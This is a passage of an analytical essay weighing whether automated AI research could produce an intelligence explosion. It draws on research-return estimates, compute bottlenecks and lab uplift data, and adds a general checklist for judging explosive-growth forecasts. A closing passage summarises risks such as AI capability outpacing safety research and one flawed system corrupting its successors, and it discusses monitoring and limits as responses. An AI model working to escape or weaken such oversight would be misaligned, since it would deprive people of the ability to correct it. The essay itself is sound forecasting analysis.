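The same equation reaches infinity less than two months later. Chan and colleagues reject that result as physically impossible, but the tenfold speed-up is also a bold extrapolation. It assumes that r stays at its historical value through nine doublings, which make software about 500 times as efficient. The timing also depends on more than r. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies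 the pace of discovery by 2.6, when duplicated work should keep that multiple below two.

Chan and colleagues also list reasons why r itself could be wrong. The historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly, so some of what looks like better software may have come from more chips. That would make r too high for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting the people who published papers, which could bias r in either direction.

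### Chips for experiments

Testing ideas in AI research takes computing power. Suppose a laboratory has enough for 100 large experiments a month. With a thousand times as many researchers, it can choose those experiments much more carefully, but it still gets only 100 results a month.

More efficient algorithms might let the laboratory run more experiments. If small experiments are good enough and algorithms become ten times as efficient, each experiment needs a tenth of the computing power, and the laboratory can run 1,000 instead of 100. But researchers may have to test an idea at close to the scale of the laboratory's best model to know whether it will work in that model. If so, the laboratory uses each gain in efficiency to make its best model more powerful, the experiments have to become more ambitious to match, and the number of experiments stays at 100.

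*Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) uses changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to estimate how well one can replace the other. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

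Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting faster. Their argument holds only if useful experiments can stay small. Chan and colleagues better support that assumption by noting that researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and could get better at it. Training time is a separate obstacle because a major run can take three months or more. This sets a minimum length for each cycle of improvement, unless the laboratory can keep improving the same model after its main training.

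Hans Gundlach and colleagues raise a different problem in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025). They retrained older kinds of model with and without particular inventions, then extrapolated the differences to the scale of the largest models. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and that all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps much more in a large training run than in a small one.

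Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithm quality, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company increases its training compute.

Gains that don't depend on scale amounted to only about 9% a year. If a laboratory with fixed computing power could make only those gains, and its research effort grew as fast as in Tadepalli's data, r would be about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found scale-dependent improvements because they were building ever larger models. A laboratory that couldn't get more chips would have a strong reason to look for other kinds. We can't tell from the historical record how many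 it would find, because no leading company has worked under that limit.

### Lossy self-improvement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI has become central to building AI, but expects friction to keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential. He thinks the research AI can automate is too narrow, because an AI agent can improve a single test score, whereas the best researchers make many improvements work together. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, people were very excited about "AutoML", software that would search automatically for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

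Lambert also doubts that a laboratory can make good use of thousands of agents at once. Agents built on similar models tend to have similar ideas, and somebody has to direct them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but he asks how many people could come up with 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. AI could eventually hand out the tasks, though he expects models to have the same difficulty. Managers will also still have to decide which projects receive billions of dollars' worth of computing power, however good the models get.

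Much of this is one practitioner's judgement, but an experiment by Cunningham and others at METR supports part of it. They asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared the cost with that of human work. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but found almost no more after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 in labour for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. If research in general were like this, a million extra agents would soon run out of easy improvements. But this is one narrow task, and a better model might find improvements that these agents missed.

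Lambert's forecast of a straight line also depends on the scale, because the linear rise in ECI scores already reflects exponential growth in computing power.

### Efficiency and capability

The estimates of r assume that enough mediocre AI researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli points out that, by that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's paper of 27 October 2026 therefore divides progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much research each chip produces on those tasks.

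An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but the research is still held up by the tasks people do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the laboratory gets no more AI labour in total.

Tadepalli calculates one return for efficiency and one for capability, and both must exceed 1. The return on efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research staff, or 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. (These are continuous yearly rates; 0.86 means growing about 2.4-fold a year.) For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test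 tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He calculates a return on capability of 3.45.

This second number depends heavily on how well one research task can substitute for another. Suppose AI does 90% of the tasks at no cost, and all the human researchers move to the other 10%. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, its output can rise at most tenfold, as in the earlier discussion of bottlenecks. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for each other, the limit is about 370-fold. He takes that assumption from a model of AI and the whole economy, because nobody has measured this substitution well for AI research.

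When Tadepalli varied all the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it reflects the ranges he chose. His model also leaves out computing power for experiments and research judgement better than any person's. Including the first would lower the share if experiments are a bottleneck, and including the second could raise it.

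In Tadepalli's model, learning how quickly a fixed level of performance gets cheaper to run would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than learning all the other inputs together. Companies, however, mostly publish evidence about the range of work their models can do.

### Much faster without running away

AI could speed up research enormously even if the returns exponent, r, is below 1. Suppose software doubles in efficiency every 12 months while people do the research. AI then takes over and makes research ten times as fast, so the next doubling takes 1.2 months. If r is 0.8, each later doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. Efficiency still doubles about six and a half times in the first year after the takeover. At the end of that year, a doubling takes three months, which is slower than just after the takeover but four times as fast as before it.

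That would be more than six years of progress in one year, with no runaway loop. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of progress in months or less, and say that this requires self-sustaining acceleration. But a big enough initial jump can produce that pace without self-sustaining acceleration, as in this example.

Davidson and Houlden therefore model the initial speed-up separately from the returns to later research. Using a model with uncertain inputs, they guess that a software explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Still, evidence that r is slightly below 1 would do little to reassure someone worried about the next two or three years.

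### What has happened so far

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

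AI has also done very well on well-defined research tasks. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another project, AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

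An AI's ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and another Claude model judged that Mythos Preview would have made a better choice in 64% of them. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. So AI can help a researcher who has gone wrong, but this is far from showing that it could direct the research alone.

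Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude "leads", meaning does with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The company sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task and weighted them by the time staff spend on them. It published only the totals and used its own models to rate the tasks, so outsiders can't check the figure. Even if the figure is accurate, the remaining tasks may limit how fast research can go, so a 26% share of the work doesn't imply a 26% increase in speed.

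Evidence that AI can't yet do researchers' work has also been thin. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. Most of the formal tests had become too easy for the models, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

The overall pace of progress has changed much less than the amount of code. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace, and it estimates that AI would have to help staff about ten times as much as it does now to double that pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a competing guess, that progress would double if everyone worked about five times as fast. A model by the AI Futures Project puts the required speedup at about eight times. If either of those last two figures is right, a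 real fourfold uplift should already have sped up progress considerably. If it hasn't, the real uplift is most likely much smaller.

The ECI record also shows no explosion. The best score kept rising at 14 points a year while AI went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. This is fairly good evidence against a large, lasting speed-up, but a recent one could easily go undetected. Most of that yearly gain probably comes from extra computing power, so doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would raise it only to about 18 or 19 points. After six months, the best score would be about two points above the old trend.

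One model, Mythos Preview, did appear to jump in ECI score, but the essay *Over eight months of progress in two* gives reasons for caution. It notes that leaked information describes Mythos as larger than earlier Claude models, so extra computing power may have produced a one-time gain. Anthropic may also have tuned the model more closely to its own internal tests than to the public ones that Epoch AI uses. The technology writer Ramez Naam used Claude to put the score on Epoch AI's scale and got a less impressive result, though his chart has at least one wrong number. In a later essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

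Naam's reading fits the record to date better than the claim that an explosion has begun, but it is less useful for predicting what comes next. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that existing measurements aren't good enough to forecast one.

A large speedup in coding can produce a much smaller speedup in research overall. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time, and AI makes coding eight times as fast. The other half takes as long as before, so the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

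Anthropic has already run into one cause of such losses. Its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. The company has added an automated reviewer, and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website before they reached users. If AI takes over more of the review, a larger part of the eightfold gain could reach the finished product, until another step becomes the bottleneck.

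## Tests for a claim of explosive growth

Readers can use eight questions to test a forecast of explosive growth. The order matters a little, because they need to settle what a loop is supposed to increase before they can measure it. But an investor who knows she is easily persuaded by a good story may want to look up the base rate before she hears the pitch.

| Question | Answer that should raise belief | Answer that should lower it |
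|---|---|---|
| Which quantity is said to explode, and does it matter in itself? | Something people want more of | A proxy that can soar while little else changes |
| What are the links, and what is their measured product? | Measurements of every link, with a product above the threshold | A guess for one link, or a product far below the threshold |
| How long is a cycle? | Short enough for many trips before the deadline | So long that each trip would have to achieve a great deal |
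| Which input stays fixed? | One that is easy to replace | One that caps the total below the forecast |
| If the loop existed before, what has now changed? | Its weakest link | Only the forecast |
| How often have comparable claims come true? | Often | Rarely or never |
| What would we see within a year if the claim were true but not otherwise? | A result named in advance, which then arrives | Nothing, or results that would arrive anyway |
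| Who chose this forecast to show, and why? | Someone who would have published either answer | Someone who picked the best of many charts |

### A pitch for hundredfold growth

Suppose a company called Rota sells software that schedules staff for medical clinics. Its 250 customers each pay $4,000 a year, so its annual revenue is $1 million. The founder forecasts $100 million in five years, which means growing about 2.5-fold every year. She says more clinics will provide more data, which will reduce scheduling errors and attract still more clinics.

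The founder's best chart shows the number of shifts between errors, which rose from 100 to 1,000 last year. This means reliability rose from 99% to 99.9%. A clinic with 1,000 shifts a month now has one error instead of ten. If each error costs $50, the clinic saves $450 a month. Another tenfold improvement would look just as impressive on the chart but save the clinic only another $45 a month. The founder could also have made the same progress look dull by plotting it on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line.

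Revenue is a better quantity to forecast, though it can mislead too. Mauboussin and Callahan point out that growth creates value only if a company's return on investment exceeds its cost of capital. If Rota spends $10,000 to win a clinic that leaves after two years, before Rota has earned that money back, winning more clinics like it increases Rota's losses.

The next step is to estimate the strength of each link in the loop. In Rota's records, data grows in proportion to the number of clinics, doubling the data cuts errors by 20%, and 1% fewer errors brings about 0.5% more sign-ups. The elasticities of these links are 1, 0.32 and 0.5, and their product is 0.16. Doubling the number of clinics therefore raises the rate of sign-ups by only 12%, whereas even steady exponential growth would require that rate to double. With this loop alone, the number of clinics would grow only slightly faster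 than linearly.

The same numbers cast doubt on the founder's chart. If each doubling of data cuts errors by 20%, a tenfold cut takes more than ten doublings. Rota's data grew by 40% last year, which is about half a doubling. Nearly all the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps a single software fix that the company can't repeat.

Rota takes about four months to sign up a clinic, two to connect it and six to collect enough data to improve the product. At about a year per cycle, the loop runs five times before the deadline, and each cycle has to multiply revenue by 2.5. If a cycle took one month, there would be 60 of them, and 8% growth in each would be enough. An investor could also check the 8% after a month instead of waiting a year.

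The fixed input is the specialists who connect clinics' payroll systems. Each connection takes a specialist two weeks, so one specialist can manage about 25 clinics a year, and the plan budgets for 40 specialists. Even if all 40 started tomorrow and no clinic ever left, Rota would have 5,250 clinics after five years and revenue of $21 million.

A claim of explosive growth should explain what has changed. Rota has sold this software for three years, and its revenue grew by 40% a year with the same loop in place. The founder can point to a new tool that lets a specialist connect a clinic in a day, which raises the limit from 25 clinics a year to about 250. That is a good reason to expect growth above 40%, whereas saying that the company had reached an inflection point would only repeat the forecast. But the tool doesn't make more clinics want the software, and the loop's product is still 0.16.

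### Updating a base rate

Suppose the investor has a file of 1,000 plans from companies of about this size that promised a hundredfold rise in five years, and none succeeded. She shouldn't put Rota's chance at zero, because then no evidence could change her mind. Mauboussin and Callahan mention a standard correction, 1/(N + 2), where N is the number of past cases. For 1,000 failures it gives 1 in 1,002, so she starts from about 1 in 1,000.

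To update that figure, she can use Bayes' theorem in the form

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true) / (chance of the evidence if it is false).

She needs a result that is likely if the plan will succeed and unlikely if it won't. Suppose she picks 500 new clinics within six months with no increase in the sales budget. She thinks this has a 60% chance of happening if the plan will succeed and a 3% chance if it won't, so it is 20 times as likely in the first case. Seeing it would raise her odds from 1:999 to 20:999, or about a 2% chance. To reach even odds, she would need evidence about 1,000 times as likely if the plan will succeed as if it won't.

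More familiar signs of success are much weaker evidence. Revenue might have a 90% chance of doubling this year if the plan is sound and a 30% chance if it isn't, since plenty of companies can double their revenue once by spending investors' money. Seeing it double would then raise the chance that the plan is sound from 0.1% to only 0.3%. Evidence also has to be new. If a magazine reports the 500 clinics, the investor can't multiply her odds by 20 again, because she has already counted them.

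The investor's estimate of 3% assumes that she chose which result to look for. If the founder tracks 100 unrelated measures, and each has a 3% chance of a spectacular year by luck, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will have had such a year. The investor then learns almost nothing from a spectacular chart. But she shouldn't discount the founder's claim further for optimism, because the 1,000 failed plans in her file also came from optimistic founders who wanted money.

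In a real case, the evidence is harder to quantify. In autumn 2025, the software company Oracle forecast that its cloud revenue would rise from $10 billion to $166 billion in five years, or 75% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan found no US company since 1950 that had grown this fast for five years from starting revenue of at least $5.6 billion. They agree that Oracle's odds are better than this record implies, because customers had signed contracts for a large amount of future work. But those contracts will produce the forecast revenue only if the customers can pay. Oracle and OpenAI are also partners in Stargate, a data-centre venture, so their two forecasts partly depend on each other and neither is independent support for the other.

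### Automated AI research

The claim that automated AI research will cause an explosion does better than Rota on some of these questions, but it also has a problem with the choice of quantity. One of the best-known measures of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that an AI can complete. Ord warns that even an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests. The system might still be poor at learning from few examples or having new ideas.

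In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such charts already overstate what AI can do. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI for work that is messier than computer-marked tests. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. These data cover only four months at one company, and Anthropic has not published comparable data. Still, forecasters who care about real research should prefer this kind of measure to computer-marked tests.

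For the links, a rough estimate is that research effort rises 9% per ECI point, but self-sustaining acceleration needs about 15%. Burtsev also identifies a loss that is easy to overlook. Some of AI's useful work never reaches the next system because it fails review or nobody has time to test it. If the gains would otherwise give a reproduction number of 1.2, losing half of them this way lowers it to 0.6.

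An analyst who checks each loop separately can also underestimate the total feedback, because loops that each fall short of the threshold can exceed it together.

A cycle that includes a major training run takes months. Computing power for experiments is the input most likely to stay fixed. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their cycle times, particularly for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Outsiders could then see whether the cycles were getting shorter, which benchmark scores can't show.

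The strongest argument for the claim is that the loop has changed, since people had to do the research in every earlier loop between computers and their designers. It is less clear how much this should raise belief in the claim today, because AI does much of the coding at these companies but people still direct most of the research.

For evidence that could appear within a year, Burtsev suggests looking at whether each gain in AI's research ability does more than the last to produce the next one, rather than at the speed of progress alone. A new benchmark record is weak evidence, since the existing trend regularly produces records. If the best ECI score rose by 19 points in a year instead of 14, while computing power grew no faster than usual, that would be much better evidence that algorithms were improving faster. A second such year with an even larger rise would be evidence that the speed-up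 was reinforcing itself.

It helps to write such predictions down before the results come in. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites people to do this for benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Registering a forecast also makes it harder to choose afterwards which results to show. Selective reporting is a concern with AI companies, which publish their own estimates of uplift and have reasons both to impress investors and to reassure regulators.

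### Where caution failed

Most of these questions give reasons for doubt, but using them to dismiss every steep forecast would sometimes be a bad mistake. People are poor at imagining compound growth. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. Often two-thirds of them gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with it helped. It does help to calculate the result. Growth of 10% a month for three years multiplies the starting amount by about 31, while simply adding up the monthly percentages gives a multiple of only 4.6.

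Many professional forecasters underestimated AI, even though they know how to compound a growth rate. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 participants, including subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the results AI later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

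The investor's method can also compare the two groups. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but the results are too closely related to count as separate evidence.

These forecasters were too cautious about AI but too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. A blanket rule to expect more growth would have improved their AI forecasts but made their carbon capture forecasts worse.

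AI experts made a similar mistake more recently. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a panel predicted in late 2025 how AI would score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, though by less than the five-year gap suggests.

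Even people who expected rapid progress underestimated some of it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews the predictions of 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Result by the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
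| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure. Even with a better figure, the two- to threefold growth that many respondents assumed would have given at most about $19 billion, which is still far too low. The Cybench forecasts may have been wrong partly because some respondents were too suspicious of AI companies, which they thought would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. Asking who chose a forecast can therefore mislead readers if they guess at that person's motives without checking what he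 or she has published before.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic: things they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. But his comparison covers a period when AI was advancing quickly, and optimists look good in any such period. Someone who scored forecasts of ChatGPT's growth in late 2026 might rank the same groups differently.

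A forecaster can guard against both errors by extending the current trend before considering any argument for departing from it. In the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor the median of all their forecasts showed an advantage over a simple formula that did this. Rota's revenue is growing 40% a year, which would take it to $5.4 million after five years. The founder who projects $100 million has to explain the difference, and so does a sceptic who expects $2 million.

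These misses are weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion than they may appear. Forecasters underestimated fast growth, but they could have avoided many of the misses by extending a steady trend. An intelligence explosion would require the growth rate itself to keep rising, and a good record of predicting steady exponentials is little help in judging whether it will.

### Which past cases count as comparable

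The investor in Rota could look up 1,000 similar plans, but people disagree about which cases are similar to self-improving AI. Hanson compares it with earlier jumps in economic growth, such as the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky has said that if he had to choose, he would compare it with the origin of life and the start of human design, both of which changed how improvement itself worked. Others group the claim with prophecies of a coming new world, which have all failed so far.

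The choice of base rate can matter more than any evidence that follows. Evidence that is 20 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false raises a 1 in 1,000 chance to 2%, and a 1 in 20 chance to 51%.

Yudkowsky thinks base rates work well only when the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as the old ones resemble one another. He accepts that students, who expect to finish essays well before the deadline, would predict better by asking when they finished the last few. But he doesn't think three or four turning points in the history of life and the economy tell us much about AI, and would rather reason about causes and settle for vague predictions. Hanson worries that people who reason this way can always find something special about their own case. He trusts comparisons based on simple features known to matter elsewhere much more than long chains of argument about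 a system's inner workings.

Both objections seem right, so there is no single correct base rate for AI. Hanson used his comparison to suggest that the world economy might one day double every few weeks, so it isn't even a cautious one. A forecaster can at least choose the comparison before looking up its success rate, and then try a few others. If the answer runs from 2% to 51%, reporting that range is more honest than reporting either number. Measuring the loop itself will narrow the range more than further argument about history.

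### What to do with a 2% chance

Suppose Rota wins its 500 clinics, and the investor now gives the plan a 2% chance. The founder offers her a tenth of the company for $2 million. If revenue reaches $100 million, the company might be worth $500 million and her share $50 million. A 2% chance of $50 million is worth $1 million on average, so she should turn down the offer unless her share would also be worth a good deal in the other 98% of cases.

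An established competitor faces the same 2% chance and should probably act on it. If Rota's success would cost the competitor $300 million, the expected loss is $6 million. Spending $1 million on its own quick-installation tool is worthwhile if that would halve the damage. Unlike the investor, who can put her money into something else, the competitor can't avoid the risk by ignoring it.

The same reasoning applies to an AI explosion, where the possible harm is much greater. Ord warns that AI's abilities could improve faster than safety research or society's ability to respond, the leading developer could pull far ahead of its rivals, and one badly designed system could corrupt all its successors. His possible responses range from careful monitoring to limits on how fast capability may increase each month and bans on some kinds of research. At 2%, monitoring is easy to justify because it takes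 few resources and would help to show whether the 2% is too high or too low. A ban would be far more restrictive, so the case for one depends on how likely it is to prevent the harm and on what useful research it would stop.

This reasoning fails if the 2% is only a guess. Inventing a 0.1% chance of earning billions could justify the investment by Hanson's imagined firm, just as inventing a small chance of disaster could justify any expensive precaution.
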